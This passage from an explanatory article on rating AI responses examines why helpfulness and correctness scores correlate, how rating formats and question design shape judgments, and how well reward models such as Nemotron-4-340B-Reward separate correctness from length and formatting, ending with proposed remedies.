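| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
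| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Raters didn't equate length with helpfulness, but their helpfulness and correctness scores share 89% of their variation (the square of their 0.94 correlation). Adding both scores in a reward formula therefore counts nearly the same judgment twice.

Wang and colleagues think the quality of the responses explains this. Stronger models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses, and nearly all were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4. Factual accuracy was therefore the main difference between helpful and unhelpful responses.

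The definitions also overlap. The *HelpSteer* guidelines told raters that a correct response "covers everything required in the instruction", which is close to what most people mean by helpful. The later HelpSteer3 guidelines from Wang and colleagues also treat missing information and unwarranted refusals as correctness problems, so a refusal can get a low correctness score even if it contains no false statement.

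These explanations probably don't account for the whole correlation between correctness and helpfulness. In the final HelpSteer2 data, agreement between raters was 0.79 for each score. If raters' errors on one score were unrelated to their errors on the other, averages of three such ratings could correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the two words meant the same thing. The actual correlation is 0.94. The difference is small, and the measure of agreement isn't quite a correlation, but it seems likely that some errors carried over from one score to the other.

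Errors that raise both scores aren't necessarily a halo effect. A copy editor who misses a wrong dose will rate the response too high for correctness and then, reasonably, too high for helpfulness. With or without a halo effect, the second score adds little to the first.

### Ratings that come apart

Separate questions can produce more distinct judgments. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), 420 crowd workers compared pairs of answers to search queries, some written by people and some by GPT-4o. They made 47,320 judgments on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow, which covered more aspects of the topic and which was better overall.

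Correlations between the pooled answers ranged from 0.18, for breadth and ease of following, to 0.57, for breadth and depth. The answers about content clustered together but were only loosely related to ease of following. A halo effect that influenced every question equally would have raised all the correlations.

The gap from HelpSteer2 is smaller than it looks, because Gienapp and colleagues used a rank correlation, which usually gives lower figures than an ordinary correlation. For bell-shaped data, their 0.57 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.78. Noise also lowers correlations, and agreement among the workers was only 0.19, or 0.41 without roughly the least competent quarter. More importantly, the study left out factual correctness because checking answers against their sources takes too much work. It therefore shows that crowd workers can tell breadth from readability,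 but leaves open whether they can tell accuracy from either.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that feature ratings in PRISM reflect both a shared impression and separate information about each feature. The 1,396 participants first said how much each of seven features mattered to them, then rated their preferred responses on those features. Among the 21 models, those with higher average ratings on one feature tended to have higher average ratings on the others, as they would if each model had a general reputation.

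But participants who put a relatively high priority on one feature gave higher scores to models that other participants had rated well on that feature. The average effect was 0.93 rating points for a standard step in priority, and it fell to −0.06 when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong feature. A smaller effect remained after they removed each model's average across all seven features. Averages over many people can therefore contain information about separate features, even if one person's scores for one response don't.

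People may not be judging accuracy when they call a response factual, though. Participants found longer responses more factual and informative, while including more names and numbers made almost no difference.

### Whole answers or single sentences?

The best way to ask raters for a score also depends on the feature. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers that doctors, GPT-4 and a Llama model had written to real patients' questions. Each physician judged half of their assigned answers as a whole and half one sentence at a time. The table shows how well the physicians agreed. It gives two figures for the sentence ratings because the researchers scored them in two ways.

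| Feature | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

A physician can judge a wrong dose from the sentence that contains it. Relevance depends on how the sentences together fit the question, and a missing warning isn't in any sentence. Bologna and colleagues therefore recommend rating correctness for each sentence and relevance for the whole answer. Rating sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole, but scores based on three sentences closely tracked scores based on six.

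The agreement score of 0.90 may make the method look better than it is. The measure doesn't account for how common each verdict is, so two physicians who each marked a random 95% of sentences as correct would score about 0.86. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the ratings are distinct, since physicians could agree on two scores that measure the same thing.

### Asking about a feature changes the answer

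If a question about accuracy leads the copy editor to check the dose, the score records a concern they wouldn't otherwise have had.

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in conjoint experiments, where people choose between hypothetical candidates described by a short list of attributes. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, assume that a voter's weights add up to 1 and keep the same proportions when some attributes are missing. An experiment that shows only a few attributes then multiplies the effect of each by

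1 / (total real-world weight of the attributes shown)

If gender has a weight of 0.05 and age 0.15, showing only those two multiplies both by five, and gender's weight becomes 0.25.

Across 67 experiments, the effect of a candidate's gender was smaller when the list of attributes was longer. Fu and Li also ran their own experiment, in which 1,200 Americans saw two, four, six, eight or ten attributes. The effect of gender shrank overall as the number of attributes increased, though it was unexpectedly large with eight.

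Raters of AI responses see every feature, whichever ones the form asks about, so the comparison is indirect. A rater might normally give layout a weight of 0.5, tone 0.3 and accuracy 0.2. If a form that mentions only tone and accuracy narrows attention in the same way, that rater would give tone 0.6 and accuracy 0.4. Hosking and colleagues saw signs of such an effect in people who had just checked for errors.

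Even the rating format can affect a rater's judgment. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge the same responses twice, once by scoring each and once by choosing between two. A student's preference matched across the formats 60% of the time. Two different students using the same format matched 54% of the time when scoring and 59% when choosing, so switching formats changed the answers about as much as switching students. Some of the mismatch across formats is ordinary inconsistency, which would occur even if a student used the same format twice.

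Whether drawing raters' attention to a feature is a problem depends on what the score is for. If developers want to know whether the dose in a response is right, they should want raters to check it. If they want to know how much users care about a feature, asking about it may mislead them. PRISM's participants rated the importance of safety at 81 out of 100 on average, yet Chen and colleagues found that cautionary phrases had almost no effect on their scores. Those phrases didn't make responses seem safer either, so they may be a poor measure of safety. Length had the largest effect, though the survey never mentioned it. Unprompted comments revealed more about length, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave it less weight in later ones.

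### Can reward models keep the scores apart?

Even when raters score features separately, a reward model still has to learn to tell those features apart. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with right and wrong responses to the same prompt, each in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. Some errors were tiny, such as a response about Schrödinger's cat that used "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model scored that response 4.47 and the correct one 4.48. It gave a longer response with the same mistake 4.66.

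Liu and colleagues examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2 to give separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Ideally, right responses would score higher on correctness at any length, and long responses would score higher on verbosity whether right or wrong. The correctness score clearly separated right responses from wrong ones only on safety questions, where one response refused a harmful request and the other complied. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

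Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble separating correctness from other features. Results for different combinations of style are better evidence for this than the overlap between scores for right and wrong answers, because a model that couldn't do the mathematics would also produce that overlap. The table compares the NVIDIA model with the model that had the best average on the benchmark.

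| Style of the two responses | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right one is longer or more formatted | 81.0% | 89.0% |
| Same style | 71.4% | 74.7% |
| Wrong one is longer or more formatted | 56.1% | 46.6% |

Style affected both models, but the NVIDIA model lost 25 points between the first and last rows, while the other lost 42. The NVIDIA model may have lost less because it learned verbosity separately, but it is also about 40 times larger and was trained on different data.

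These results are from 2024, and newer reward models get higher overall scores on the benchmark. Those models pick the right response more often, but a model with a single score can do that too. Researchers don't seem to have repeated the test of separate correctness and verbosity scores on a newer model, so it is unclear whether the two scores have become more distinct.

### Three remedies

Having each rater score only one feature prevents a person's score for tone from influencing their score for accuracy. The tone itself can still affect the accuracy score, because the rater reads the whole response.

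Asking AI judges about one feature at a time has had mixed results. When Sunkavalli had six models score each essay criterion in a separate request, the typical leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. When Gienapp and colleagues asked GPT-4o their questions one at a time, the average correlation between features rose from 0.74 to 0.81. They suspect that seeing all the questions together helped the model tell them apart. GPT-4o's answers also became more consistent on most questions, and less noise raises correlations, so the two results may not conflict. Human raters could also mix features when asked about only one, since a rater who is asked only about accuracy has nowhere else to record a dislike of the tone.

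Several people rated each response in HelpSteer2, so researchers could easily check how much it would help to have each rater judge only one feature. They could compare one rater's correctness scores with another's helpfulness scores. If those correlated at about 0.79, the level at which two raters agree on either feature, the two questions would be measuring practically the same thing. A much lower correlation would mean that most of the 0.94 came from each rater's score on one feature affecting their score on the other.

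Using experts only for accuracy is better when the other raters can't recognise a mistake. It also saves money if the nurse checks three sentences and leaves tone to someone else. But expertise doesn't remove the halo effect, since trained essay markers may show it too. Crowd workers missed errors in assertive responses. The nurse would probably be harder to fool with a confidently stated dose, but might still give a rude answer a lower accuracy score.

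The clearest test uses pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. If only the stated drug dose changes, the accuracy score should change and the tone score should not. Any change in the tone score directly measures how much accuracy affects it. Such pairs are hard to write because shortening a response, for example, usually removes content too. Each rater should see only one version, because seeing both would draw attention to the difference.

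These difficulties make single-feature pairs more suitable for checking a sample of the ratings than for collecting all of them. A sample could be enough to correct the rest if one feature affects another's score by a consistent amount. For example, if a one-point change in tone alone moves the accuracy score by half a point, developers can subtract half the tone score from the accuracy score before training.
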